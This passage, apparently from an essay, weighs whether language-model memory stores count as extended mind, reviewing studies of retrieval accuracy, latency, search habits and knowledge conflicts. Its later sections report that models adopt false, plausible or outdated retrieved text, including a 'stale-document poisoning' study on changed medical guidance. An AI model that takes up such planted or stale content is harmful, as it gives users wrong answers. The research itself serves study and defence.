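A store the size of Otto's notebook is too small to reach this limit, but current embedding models fail far below it. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of what people like and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. The embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. Even with only 46 profiles in the store, no model found all the correct ones in its top 20. Vectors of 12 numbers, fitted directly to the questions, would have been enough for those 46 profiles, and the models used up to 4,096. The failure therefore comes from how models learn to embed text.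 A language model that read all 46 profiles at once answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

Reading every entry can find ones that a similarity search misses. In *Jetriever*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to the 125 indirect questions and had a model estimate how likely each entry in the store was to be useful for the answer. This put the right entry first in 84.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for keyword search and none for a small embedding model. The answering model then applied the fact 76.0% of the time. The result depends on one company's scoring model, and the group includes researchers who built the test. The method needs a separate judgment for every entry, 241 per question in this test, at a cost of about 0.8 cents. How easy an entry is to find therefore depends partly on how much work the scaffold does for each question, and that work grows with the size of the store.

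### Speed as a condition on memory

Khan and Lipizzi turn "directly available without difficulty" into a latency budget, a limit on the time that memory may add. An agent calls its model once for each step of reasoning, but many systems search their store at most once per user message. Khan and Lipizzi want agents to read and write the store at every step. They argue that a store becomes eligible to be part of an agent's working memory, the information it keeps at hand during a task, when a lookup takes very little time compared with a step.

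Let r be the time that one reasoning step takes and c the time for one lookup, which includes embedding the query and searching the store. With f lookups, the step takes r + fc in total. If lookups may use at most a share β of that total, then fc ≤ β(r + fc), and solving for f gives the largest affordable number of lookups per step:

f_max = [β/(1 − β)] · (r/c)

Khan and Lipizzi set β at 0.1 and r at one second, which leaves about 111 milliseconds per step for memory. If the store runs inside the agent's own program and a small embedding model runs on the same machine, a lookup takes 116.6 microseconds, and the agent has time for about 953 per step. With the same store but an embedding model called over a network, a lookup takes 202 milliseconds, and the number drops to 0.55. If the store is also in the cloud, a lookup takes 312 milliseconds, and the number drops to 0.36, or roughly one lookup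 every three steps.

Khan developed the in-process store tested. But a competing database on the same machine took only about 0.35 milliseconds per search, so the large differences come from using a network and depend little on the product.

Khan and Lipizzi tested whether retrieval speed changes what an agent does by giving agents 24 security alerts over four turns. Half of the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The model could see only the last four exchanges, so it could no longer see some of its earlier investigations. Before each new investigation, the scaffold searched the store for an earlier one that matched. It could spend at most 100 milliseconds per turn on these searches, and once that time ran out, the remaining investigations went ahead unchecked. Khan and Lipizzi then artificially slowed the store and counted the redundant investigations.

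| Added delay per lookup | Redundant investigations, of 12 possible |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 |

Each model's figures are averaged over five sets of alerts, and ranges span the two models' averages. A permutation test comparing no delay with 110 milliseconds gave p = 0.0079, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

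The delay did harm only because the scaffold skipped checks that no longer fit the time budget, which the experimenters had chosen. It never made a lookup return a wrong answer. Each turn had six alerts, so checking all of them at 110 milliseconds each would take about two-thirds of a second, and an agent allowed to wait that long could run every check. Khan and Lipizzi also tried putting the store's contents in the prompt once at the start of each turn, which even a slow store allows. The models then made only 0.4 to 0.6 redundant investigations on average, all in one of the five sets of alerts. The real advantage of a fast store here is that it can catch duplicates that arise later in a turn, which a search at the start cannot.

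In their other main experiment, a user planning a trip mentioned five constraints early on, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. By then the constraints were no longer among the four messages the model could see. Without a store, all four GPT-5-class models recalled none of the five, even when the prompt warned them that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and recalling entries, they averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. The store's speed made no difference to these scores, and Khan and Lipizzi say a store taking 100 milliseconds would have done equally well. When the prompt told the models to repeat all the constraints in every reply, they scored perfectly in every run, but in 25-turn conversations this cost more than using the store.

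The remaining errors came from what the recall tool returned, not from speed. The store kept all 244 entries that the agents saved, and every constraint that an agent missed was in the store but not among the eight entries returned. The agents could not see their earlier entries and sometimes saved the same constraint up to four times, so duplicates took up some of the eight places. When the scaffold stopped agents from saving near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0.

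The agents read the store only once per run, although a read took about 165 microseconds. Khan and Lipizzi had instructed them to search when the user asked for earlier information, which happened once per conversation, so the single read is weak evidence of how often the models would have searched on their own. But it does show that even a very fast store can play only a small part in what an agent does. Khan and Lipizzi therefore do not claim that this store was extended working memory. They make that claim only for the duplicate check, where the scaffold consulted the store before every investigation.

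### Lucy and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers invented Lucy to answer the objection that Inga has a better connection to her memory than Otto has to his notebook. Lucy's biological memory has only a low-grade link to the rest of her mind, so she may need much longer than Inga to recall that the museum is on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say she still clearly believes it, as long as she can get at the information. They would hesitate to say so if she had to "struggle hard" and got mixed results, or if she needed a psychotherapist's help.

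Lucy's memory would do badly by Khan and Lipizzi's formula. If each recollection took her ten seconds and each step of her thinking took one, the formula would allow about one recollection every 90 steps. Otto's notebook does little better, since the formula allows one lookup every 45 steps if he needs five seconds to find a page. Khan and Lipizzi accept this result for the notebook and class the notebook as extended long-term memory, which fits Clark and Chalmers's treatment of its entries as dispositional beliefs.

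This is a reasonable way to classify the notebook, but it conflicts with a stronger claim in the same paper, that "latency is what moves a store across the parity threshold" and turns a database into the agent's memory. Clark and Chalmers meant the parity principle to count Otto's notebook as part of his memory. If the notebook counts despite being too slow for working memory, then slowness alone does not make a cloud database a mere external tool. The database may also be long-term memory, provided it meets the other conditions.

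Even for working memory, the threshold depends on who is using the store. Khan and Lipizzi put human access to working memory at 50 to 200 milliseconds, which allows about 0.6 to 2 lookups per one-second step. A store that takes 110 milliseconds, not counting embedding time, allows about one lookup per step, so it falls within the human range. They accept that whether such a store qualifies as working memory is a matter of degree, and that it could qualify for a slower thinker but not a faster one.

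Speed can still matter to belief when a task has a deadline. Tetris players benefit from the faster rotation on the screen because the shape keeps falling while they decide. An entry that arrives after the system has acted cannot have guided the action. Otto has minutes to find out where the museum is, and an assistant planning a weekend in Leeds can wait a third of a second for Maria's file. The same delay makes an entry too late to use only in a case like the alert experiment, which strictly limits the wait.

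Clark and Chalmers begin to doubt Lucy's belief more because of effort and mixed results than because of delay. A store that takes several seconds but nearly always returns the nut allergy therefore resembles the Lucy who clearly believes, while an in-process store that answers in 100 microseconds but returns the allergy for one macaron request in ten resembles the Lucy they doubt.

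## Does the system consult the store as a matter of course?

Clark and Chalmers require that Otto rarely act without consulting his notebook when its information would be relevant. Even a store that returns the right entry for every search contributes nothing when the system doesn't search it. We could check whether Otto meets the condition by observing him for a week. Whether a language model meets it depends largely on how the scaffold connects the model to the store.

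### What starts a lookup

With always-on retrieval, the scaffold searches as soon as a query arrives, as it did in Digital Andy, and the model cannot skip the search. The system can still miss information that becomes relevant later. Suppose Maria asks for ideas for a weekend away, and the assistant, halfway through its plan, settles on the north of England. The entry about her sister in Leeds is now relevant, but the search for Maria's original words may not have returned it, and the scaffold won't search again until she writes again. The model typically sees only the passages that came back, not those ranked just below the cutoff, so it can't tell whether the store has nothing on the subject or the search missed it.

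With injected memory, the lookup happens before the model starts its response. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads a file of notes called CLAUDE.md into the context window together with any files it imports, which can import others up to four steps away. For the chat application, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves topics during a chat and carries them into new conversations. In an older version that a few organizations still use, Claude updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and the summary provides context for every new conversation outside a project. The model cannot skip a lookup that has already happened, but it lacks whatever the summary omits or has not yet been updated to include. It receives the finished text, usually without any information about how the software selected it.

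Model-initiated search shows the model the most of the retrieval process, because the model writes the query, reads the result and can search again. It also carries the greatest risk of missing an entry, since an entry stays in the store if the model never searches for it. In September 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Claude to list its tools and found that its memory consisted of two search functions for past chats. Anthropic's memory tool also depends on the model to start the search. Claude checks its notes before a task by making a tool call in its reply, which the developer's application then carries out. Anthropic says that Claude makes this check "automatically", but this means that the model habitually makes the call, not that the scaffold makes it.

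ChatGPT mixes these arrangements. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, but it does not search the user's history for every response. It looks for context "when it is likely to improve a response". Because "ChatGPT" names the whole product, this leaves open whether the model or the scaffold decides. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything that ChatGPT should "always keep in mind". A post in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* relays that recency and how often a user raises a topic affect which memories stay "top of mind". This could put an entry like Otto's museum address at a disadvantage, since he may need it only once in three years.

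Users cannot easily tell how consistently the system consults the store. ChatGPT may list sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that OpenAI measured factual recall at 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier, and adherence to the user's preferences at 71.3%, up from 55.3%. These figures do not show whether the system failed to consult the store, the search failed, or the model did not use the result.

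### Choosing what to inject

A scaffold that put every stored entry in every prompt would satisfy constancy as fully as possible, at least until the context window was full, but it would also do harm. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) gives the example of an entry recording that a user has held bitcoin since 2013. If she asks how to buy bitcoin, the entry suggests that she doesn't need a beginner's explanation. If she asks what to invest in, the entry is background, not evidence that bitcoin would suit her. If she wants help with a resume, it is irrelevant.

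Liu and Ding tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four tasks of 300 cases each. In one task, the model answered factual questions while the store held a user preference that should not have affected the answers. Its accuracy was 75.3% with no memory and 56.2% when the scaffold injected the retrieved entries word for word. Liu and Ding then added a filter that used a language model to label each retrieved entry by what kind of statement it was, whom it concerned and how well supported it was. The filter applied fixed rules to these labels to determine what could enter the prompt. The version that split entries into smaller units before labeling them raised accuracy to 75.9%.

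The filters also kept out entries that the model should have used. On the task that called for a stored preference, the model failed to apply it in 14.7% of cases with word-for-word injection, and in 20.0% and 22.3% with the two versions of the filter. A simpler filter based on relevance to the query did no better, at 22.7%. Filtering also did not solve the problem of memories that contradicted evidence in the prompt, which misled the model in 91.7% of cases without a filter, in 84% to 85% with Liu and Ding's filters, and never when the memory was off. A separate language model judged all these outcomes, and no person checked its judgments on these four tasks. Still, the trade-off is plausible however the outcomes are judged, because a filter that removes irrelevant entries will sometimes remove relevant ones too, and in those cases the system acts without its store.

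### How a model comes to search

If the model decides whether to search, something has to make it search habitually. A developer can put an instruction to search in the prompt, as Khan and Lipizzi did with the agents that searched once per conversation.

Older systems tied the search to the model's confidence. Jiang and colleagues' FLARE (2023), an example of the active RAG that Smart and colleagues discuss, determined for each sentence whether to search. Asai and colleagues' Self-RAG, published a year later, trained the model to output a special marker when it should retrieve something, and developers could set how probable the marker had to be before a search ran. Because such rules make consultation depend on doubt, a model that is confident the museum is on 51st Street doesn't search its store, whereas Otto checks his notebook whether or not he feels sure.

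Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to search. The model tries many actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. *HiPRAG* (2025) rewards a correct, well-formatted answer and adds a bonus that grows with the share of steps that neither search needlessly nor omit a necessary search. Another language model checks the steps during training. The method cut the rate of needless searches from over 27% in earlier systems to 2.3%. But the lowest rate of omitted searches, which are the errors that count against constancy, was still 29.0%.

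### Searching too little and too much

A model may already know an answer, so it is hard to judge from its answers alone whether it searches when it should. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore ran each question three ways: without a search tool, with a compulsory search, and with the choice left to the model. In one task, seven models were asked to describe 500 people, things and other entities taken from real chat logs. The researchers also worked out the best policy in hindsight, which was to search only when the compulsory search gave a better answer than no search.

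| Model | Searches by choice | Searches in hindsight | Score: no search | Score: by choice | Score: always | Score: hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0% | 51% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 59% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
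| Qwen3-30B-IT | 95% | 60% | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 57% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Models given the same tool and the same questions searched anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. No model did better when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it would have under the hindsight policy but gained nothing from it, so it was apparently searching on the wrong questions. The hindsight scores are somewhat inflated, though, because picking the better of two answers also rewards luck, and there was randomness in GPT-5.5's output.

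Always searching can make some answers worse. Searching improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the 350 questions where its unaided answer fell short, but worsened 32% of its answers to the 150 questions it already answered well.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured omissions more directly. They asked four small models (3 to 8 billion weights) 817 factual questions, ten times each without tools, and counted a search as necessary if the model got the question wrong even once. Then they offered a search tool. By their counts, the models searched on only 26% to 43% of the questions that required it, and on 17% to 34% of those that did not. The criterion is strict, since it counts a search as necessary even when a model answers correctly nine times in ten. Larger models may also behave differently.

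Cheng and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the errors. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether it needed a search and whether it was about to make one. Each corresponds to a direction in the space of those states, and in the late layers, just before the model starts its reply, the two directions were nearly at right angles. A strong signal of need therefore does little to make the model search. Most of the errors arose between the signal and the action, although the signal was already fairly weak on the factual questions. A person makes a similar mistake when he realizes that he has forgotten an address but sets off without looking it up, and Otto would not count as relying on his notebook if he did this often.

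Other studies find models searching too much. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made 0.620 searches per question on average where 0.364 would have been enough. When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven and then fell. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small model trained mainly for Tamil. An intermediate version called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages, most of them needlessly, and once searched Wikipedia for "hi". Yet its internal states almost perfectly separated prompts that needed a tool from those that did not.

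A system can consult its store more often than necessary and still meet the constancy condition, which requires only that Otto rarely act without checking his notebook. He would satisfy it even if he also checked the notebook before saying hello.

Most of these experiments used web search, where the model has some reason to think it already knows the answer. A personal store is closer to Otto's notebook. *SPIEval* (2026) tests assistants on finding information scattered across a user's phone, with models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did search the phone, but they often failed because they settled on an answer before they had enough evidence.

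### The Library Theorem

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) explicitly connects these questions with extended cognition. The theorem gives the number of reads a model needs to find one item in a store of N pages when it can read one page at a time. Without any guide to the contents, the item is equally likely to be on any page, so the model reads (N + 1)/2 pages on average. With a tree index in which each index page points to b others, every step cuts the remaining possibilities by a factor of b, so the model needs at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 reads, including the index pages. For 50 pages and b = 10, the model needs an average of 25.5 reads without the index and at most 3 with it.

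In the experiment, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o-mini had to find the four-letter string paired with a given number. Each page held ten pairs, all random, so the model could not have learned them in training. With 500 items on 50 pages, it read a median of 21 pages without an index and one with it (not counting the index), and was right 94% of the time either way. Mainen then shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages. Accuracy fell to 58%, well below the result with no index. Nothing else had changed, so the model must have been acting on the index's contents.

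The results changed when the pages held one-sentence encyclopedia facts about words such as "abattoir" and "acetylene". With a two-level index of sections and the pages within them, accuracy was 27% for 200 items and 43% for 500. At 200 items, 22 of 30 trials used up their 100,000-token allowance, and in most trials the model never read a page. Mainen concludes that the model recognized the subject and generated answers from parametric memory. He argues that an extended system exists only when the model consults the store, and that a system that bypasses the store is "a closed one".

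The bypass apparently required both familiar content and a longer route to that content, although Mainen attributes it to familiar content alone. In his tests with a single-level index, the model got 90% to 100% of the encyclopedia items right. It also did perfectly on a version in which item 247 had the value 247, reading exactly one page every time although it could have guessed.

It is unknown how a current model would behave. Mainen repeated parts of the experiment with GPT-5.4, which always answered correctly. When the pages were in order but had no index, it found an item among 500 in five reads, while GPT-4o-mini needed 21. With an index, both models needed one read. But these runs used only the random strings, not the encyclopedia facts, and did not include the shuffled index.

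### How often is often enough?

Consider an illustrative case. A model searches its store in 70% of the cases where an entry would be relevant, and a search returns the right entry 85% of the time. If the two are independent, the store informs

0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595

or about 60% of the relevant cases. Always-on retrieval with the same search gives 85%. Improving the search helps only up to a point, since even a perfect one leaves the first system at 70%. At the search rates that Cheng and colleagues found, the store would inform only 22% to 37% of cases.

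The relevant numbers for constancy are 70% and 100%, because a search that returns the wrong entry is a failure of access. Clark and Chalmers give no figure for "rarely", but it would be an odd word for three cases in ten, while one in twenty would presumably qualify. Between those rates, they would expect the notion of belief to apply less clearly as omissions become more frequent. It also matters which cases are omitted. An assistant that consults its store in 95% of relevant cases but never when it plans a meal does not have a standing belief about the nut allergy, even if it has standing beliefs about other things.

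It is also unclear which cases should count. Otto's own memory won't supply the address, so he needs the notebook whenever it is relevant. A language model doesn't always need the store when it is relevant. If GPT-5.5 searched on exactly the 39% of questions where searching helped, it would still fail the condition, taken literally, because it would act without consulting the store on the other 61%. It seems more sensible to require constancy only for information the model cannot supply itself, as with redundancy. The entry about Maria's sister in Leeds qualifies, as do most of the things people want an assistant to remember.

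### When the scaffold forces the consultation

Always-on retrieval consults the store 100% of the time because a programmer gave the model no choice. Arguably, this only imitates Otto's habit of consulting his notebook. If a nurse read him a page of it before every decision, he would be well informed without having that habit.

If the subject is the bare model, the objection is right, and it is the agency problem again, because the habit belongs to the scaffold. If the subject is the model with its scaffold, the objection is much weaker, since Inga's recall often starts without a decision too. Clark and Chalmers cared about constancy because, if Otto always uses the notebook, mentioning it adds nothing to an explanation of what he does. A search that always runs is at least as constant as one that depends on a choice.

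However, a search can run without affecting what the system does. The scaffold can guarantee that an entry reaches the context window, but not that the model uses it. If Otto opened his notebook before every decision without looking at it, we would not call that consulting it. Mainen's remedy for the bypass is to let ordinary software find the page and keep the model out of the search. This would ensure that the right page arrives, but the model could still answer from parametric memory.

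A search habit that a model learns in training is more like Otto's habit of consulting his notebook. The model keeps it across products, and it can adapt to the task. So far, though, it is much less constant than a search the scaffold runs every time.

Both kinds of consultation stop when a user turns the memory off. Anthropic lets users do this for a single chat, before the first message, and OpenAI offers temporary chats that don't use existing memories. An occasional chat like this is comparable to Otto being without his notebook in the shower. If Maria used the travel assistant this way most of the time, it would often act without her file when the file was relevant, even if the scaffold always consulted it in her other chats.

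## Do language models follow retrieved text that contradicts what they learned?

Otto automatically endorses what he reads in his notebook. We can test whether a language model treats its store the same way only when an entry contradicts the model's parametric memory, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. If the store contains "MoMA, 53rd Street" and the model answers "53rd Street", it might have given the same answer without the store. If the entry were 51st Street, we could tell from the answer which source the model had followed.

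Most experiments on knowledge conflicts use the same procedure. Researchers ask the model a question without any document and record its closed-book answer. They then write or alter a document so that it supports a different answer, put it in the prompt, ask again, and count how often the model gives the document's answer instead of its original one. In these experiments, a model "follows" a document when its answer matches the document's, whatever the reason.

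The procedure assumes that the closed-book answer represents what the model learned, which is not always true. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) mentions that conflicts can also arise within a model's parametric memory, where the model gives different answers to rewordings of one question. Such a model might change its answer after seeing a document even though the document did not cause the change.

### Early experiments

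In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answers were names and replaced the correct name in the supporting document with another. The seven models they tested ignored the altered document about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues instead used fluent passages that argued for the wrong answer throughout. Models followed these about 96% of the time when the prompt contained no other passage.

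Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the documents. If someone changes only the director's name in an article about a film, the rest of the article may still point to the real director. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments did not vary how coherent the text was.

*ClashEval* (2024) altered documents by varying amounts and tested whether models would accept both corrections and mistakes from them. When only the document was right, the two models chose its answer about equally often, GPT-4o 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still chose the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus.

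### Two patterns behind one rate

The overall rate at which a model follows retrieved text can hide a difference that matters for endorsement. Suppose a researcher gives two models 200 questions, each with a document that contradicts the correct answer. Each model has high confidence in its own answer to 100 of the questions and low confidence in its answers to the other 100.

| | Followed when sure | Followed when unsure | Followed overall |
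|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Model B | 25 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Model A follows 60% of documents whether its own answer is confident or uncertain. Model B follows 95% when its own answer is uncertain and 25% when it is confident. The overall rate can also depend on the choice of questions. If the models' own answers were confident on 160 questions and uncertain on 40, Model A would still follow 96 + 24 = 120 documents, or 60%, but Model B would follow only 40 + 38 = 78, or 39%.

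Jeripity Venkata looked for this difference in five models. The study divided 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects, used as a proxy for how often each fact appeared in training data. In the simplest test, the prompt contained one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, and the rates barely varied with page views. This is default acceptance, although a model might reasonably treat a lone statement before a question as a premise to use in its answer.

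The results changed when the conversation already contained the model's own closed-book answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence, and asked again. The table shows how often each model switched to the false answer.

| Model | Least viewed | Middle | Most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
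| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 78.7% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 52.0% | 43.4% |

Four of the models somewhat resemble Model B, though most of them still gave up their answers to well-known questions more than half the time. Gemini accepted nearly all of the contradicting text. DeepSeek's rates are low partly because it hedged in about a quarter of cases, giving neither answer.

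Models often followed the false sentence even when they knew the answer. In another version, the user's message reminded the model of what it had said, but the conversation did not contain the earlier exchange. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly on its own. Llama followed it on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

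In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) also sorted questions by whether the model could answer them without a passage. They used 3,629 questions about dated news events and had a language model write a true, a false and an uninformative passage for each. In their baseline prompt, they told the model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed. Given the false passage, DeepSeek V3 adopted the false answer to 91.6% of the questions it could not answer alone and about 63% of those it could. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 92.8% and about 70%. Both models accepted false passages somewhat less often when they could already answer correctly, but they still accepted most of them.

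Two OpenAI models were more selective. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events before its training cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) and 92.0% of those about later events. For o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, the rates were 33.9% and 80.5%. The later events may differ from the earlier ones in other ways, but no model could answer more than 10% of the questions about later events without a passage.

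When facts change, how well known they are may not be the best predictor of whether a model resists a document that contradicts what it learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a related idea by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that the count did not predict resistance once the analysis included page views. Both results could be right, because the 450 questions in that test were mostly about stable facts. If so, models resist documents most on the subjects where a store is most useful, since a trained model's knowledge of changing facts goes out of date.

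### How believable the claim is

Models are more likely to follow a false claim if it is plausible. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it for several rewordings of a question and rejected the alternative. They then showed the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

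Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. When the passage agreed with the answer the model had learned, the model chose that answer 89.2% of the time. The rate fell to 71.8% when the passage was an implausible contradiction and to 33.7% when it was a plausible one. The plausible passages came from questions with more than one defensible answer, so switching to the passage's answer was not always a factual error, but it still went against the prompt.

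Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for how a model's own expectations combine with outside evidence. They tested it on twelve models with evidence such as the output of a calculator. Let q be the model's probability for an answer before it sees the evidence and p its probability afterward. If the evidence proposes answer v, and y is some other answer, then

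p(v)/p(y) = [q(v)/q(y)]^w · e^φ

where φ is the push that the evidence gives to v, and w is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. A model that updated by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, would have w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the right answer is 127. Suppose the model favored 127 over 137 by 100 to 1, and the report multiplies the odds on 137 by 20. With w = 1, the odds on 137 become 20/100, or 1 to 5, and the model keeps its answer. With w = 0.4, its earlier odds shrink from 100 to 100^0.4, or about 6.3, so the odds on 137 become 20/6.3, or about 3.2 to 1, and the model switches to 137. If it had favored 127 by 10,000 to 1, those odds would shrink to about 40, and it would keep 127. A model with w = 0.4 can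 therefore still reject a report, but it has to be much surer of its own answer than a Bayesian reasoner would.

The formula also implies that a source misleads a model most when it makes the mistakes the model itself tends to make, because the model already assigns those answers a fairly high probability. Kawada and Kellis found that such errors reduced accuracy more steeply than random errors at the same rate.

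This may be why outdated documents can be so persuasive, since a model could well have read the old advice many times in training. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed, including guidance on the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. They counted how often a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly when given an outdated document. For GPT-5.5, this happened on 74 of 83 medical questions, but on only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The prompt apparently told the model to follow the document, so the medical figure doesn't measure default behavior. But it shows that a model can know the current advice and still usually give the old advice when given an outdated document.

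### When documents disagree

A search often returns several documents, which may contradict one another as well as what the model learned. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages, one that agreed with what the model had learned and one that contradicted it, and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was implausible and 59.7 when it was plausible. Five smaller models also did worse with plausible contradictions, and none scored above 67.1 in either case.

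Repetition also affects whether models follow retrieved text. When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradicting passage until it was as long as a version with added explanations, models relied on it about as much as on the explanations, or more. In their repetition tests, the remaining errors tended to favor whichever answer appeared more often. Chen and colleagues found something similar in 2022. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models in that study gave a memorized answer less than 3.6% of the time when they received 50 to 100 passages. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that when Chen and colleagues edited some of the passages so that they no longer supported an answer, the models largely ignored the edits and still gave a name from the passages. A store that contains the same error in many chunks may therefore mislead a model more than a store that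 contains it once.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models use dates to judge if a document still applies. They showed each model the same historical document twice, once with a date on which its advice was still valid and once with a date on which it was not. A model should follow the document the first time and reject it the second. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did this in 7 of 50 cases when given only the dates. When the prompt also explained when the advice had stopped applying, it did so in 47 cases, or in all 50 if the explanation was in a table. A large Qwen model did so in all 50 cases with either kind of explanation.

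The scaffold can also choose between documents before the model sees them, so part of what looks like the model's judgment about its store can be a ranking rule that a programmer wrote. Ahmed and colleagues built a search that gave about equal weight to a document's closeness in meaning and its date, with a small bonus for text about replacing earlier guidance. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, this ranking reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in law and medicine, but when the dates were wrong, the search never chose the current document.

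### What the prompt tells the model

The wording of the prompt changed behavior more than anything else Jeripity Venkata varied. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. Gemini had accepted almost everything in the earlier tests, though it was evidently able to reject false text. The same instruction had less effect on the two models with downloadable weights, Llama and DeepSeek, which still followed the sentence 50.6% and 70.8% of the time.

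Sun and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on such instructions. Their prompt also told GPT-5.2 to use its own knowledge, but it still mostly followed plausible passages that contradicted that knowledge. When they told it to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that matched its knowledge. A whole passage may be harder for a model to ignore than a single sentence, and Sun and colleagues also used a multiple-choice format, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

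Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of adding an instruction more cleanly. They showed two small models outdated medical documents under a neutral heading, with and without an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The instruction raised the share of answers that the documents spoiled from 37% to 75% for Qwen and from 30% to 66% for Llama. It made 19 answers worse and none better in each model. Without the instruction, these models kept most of their correct answers, unlike the models in Jeripity Venkata's test with a single sentence. The year in the heading may have helped, and Ahmed and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without a document.

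Asking a model to check a passage can backfire. Lai and Huang compared their baseline prompt with one that told the model to verify that the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to base its answer mainly on it. The table shows the results for events before the training cutoff.

| Model | False answers adopted: baseline | False answers adopted: checking | True passages answered correctly: baseline | True passages answered correctly: checking |
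|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

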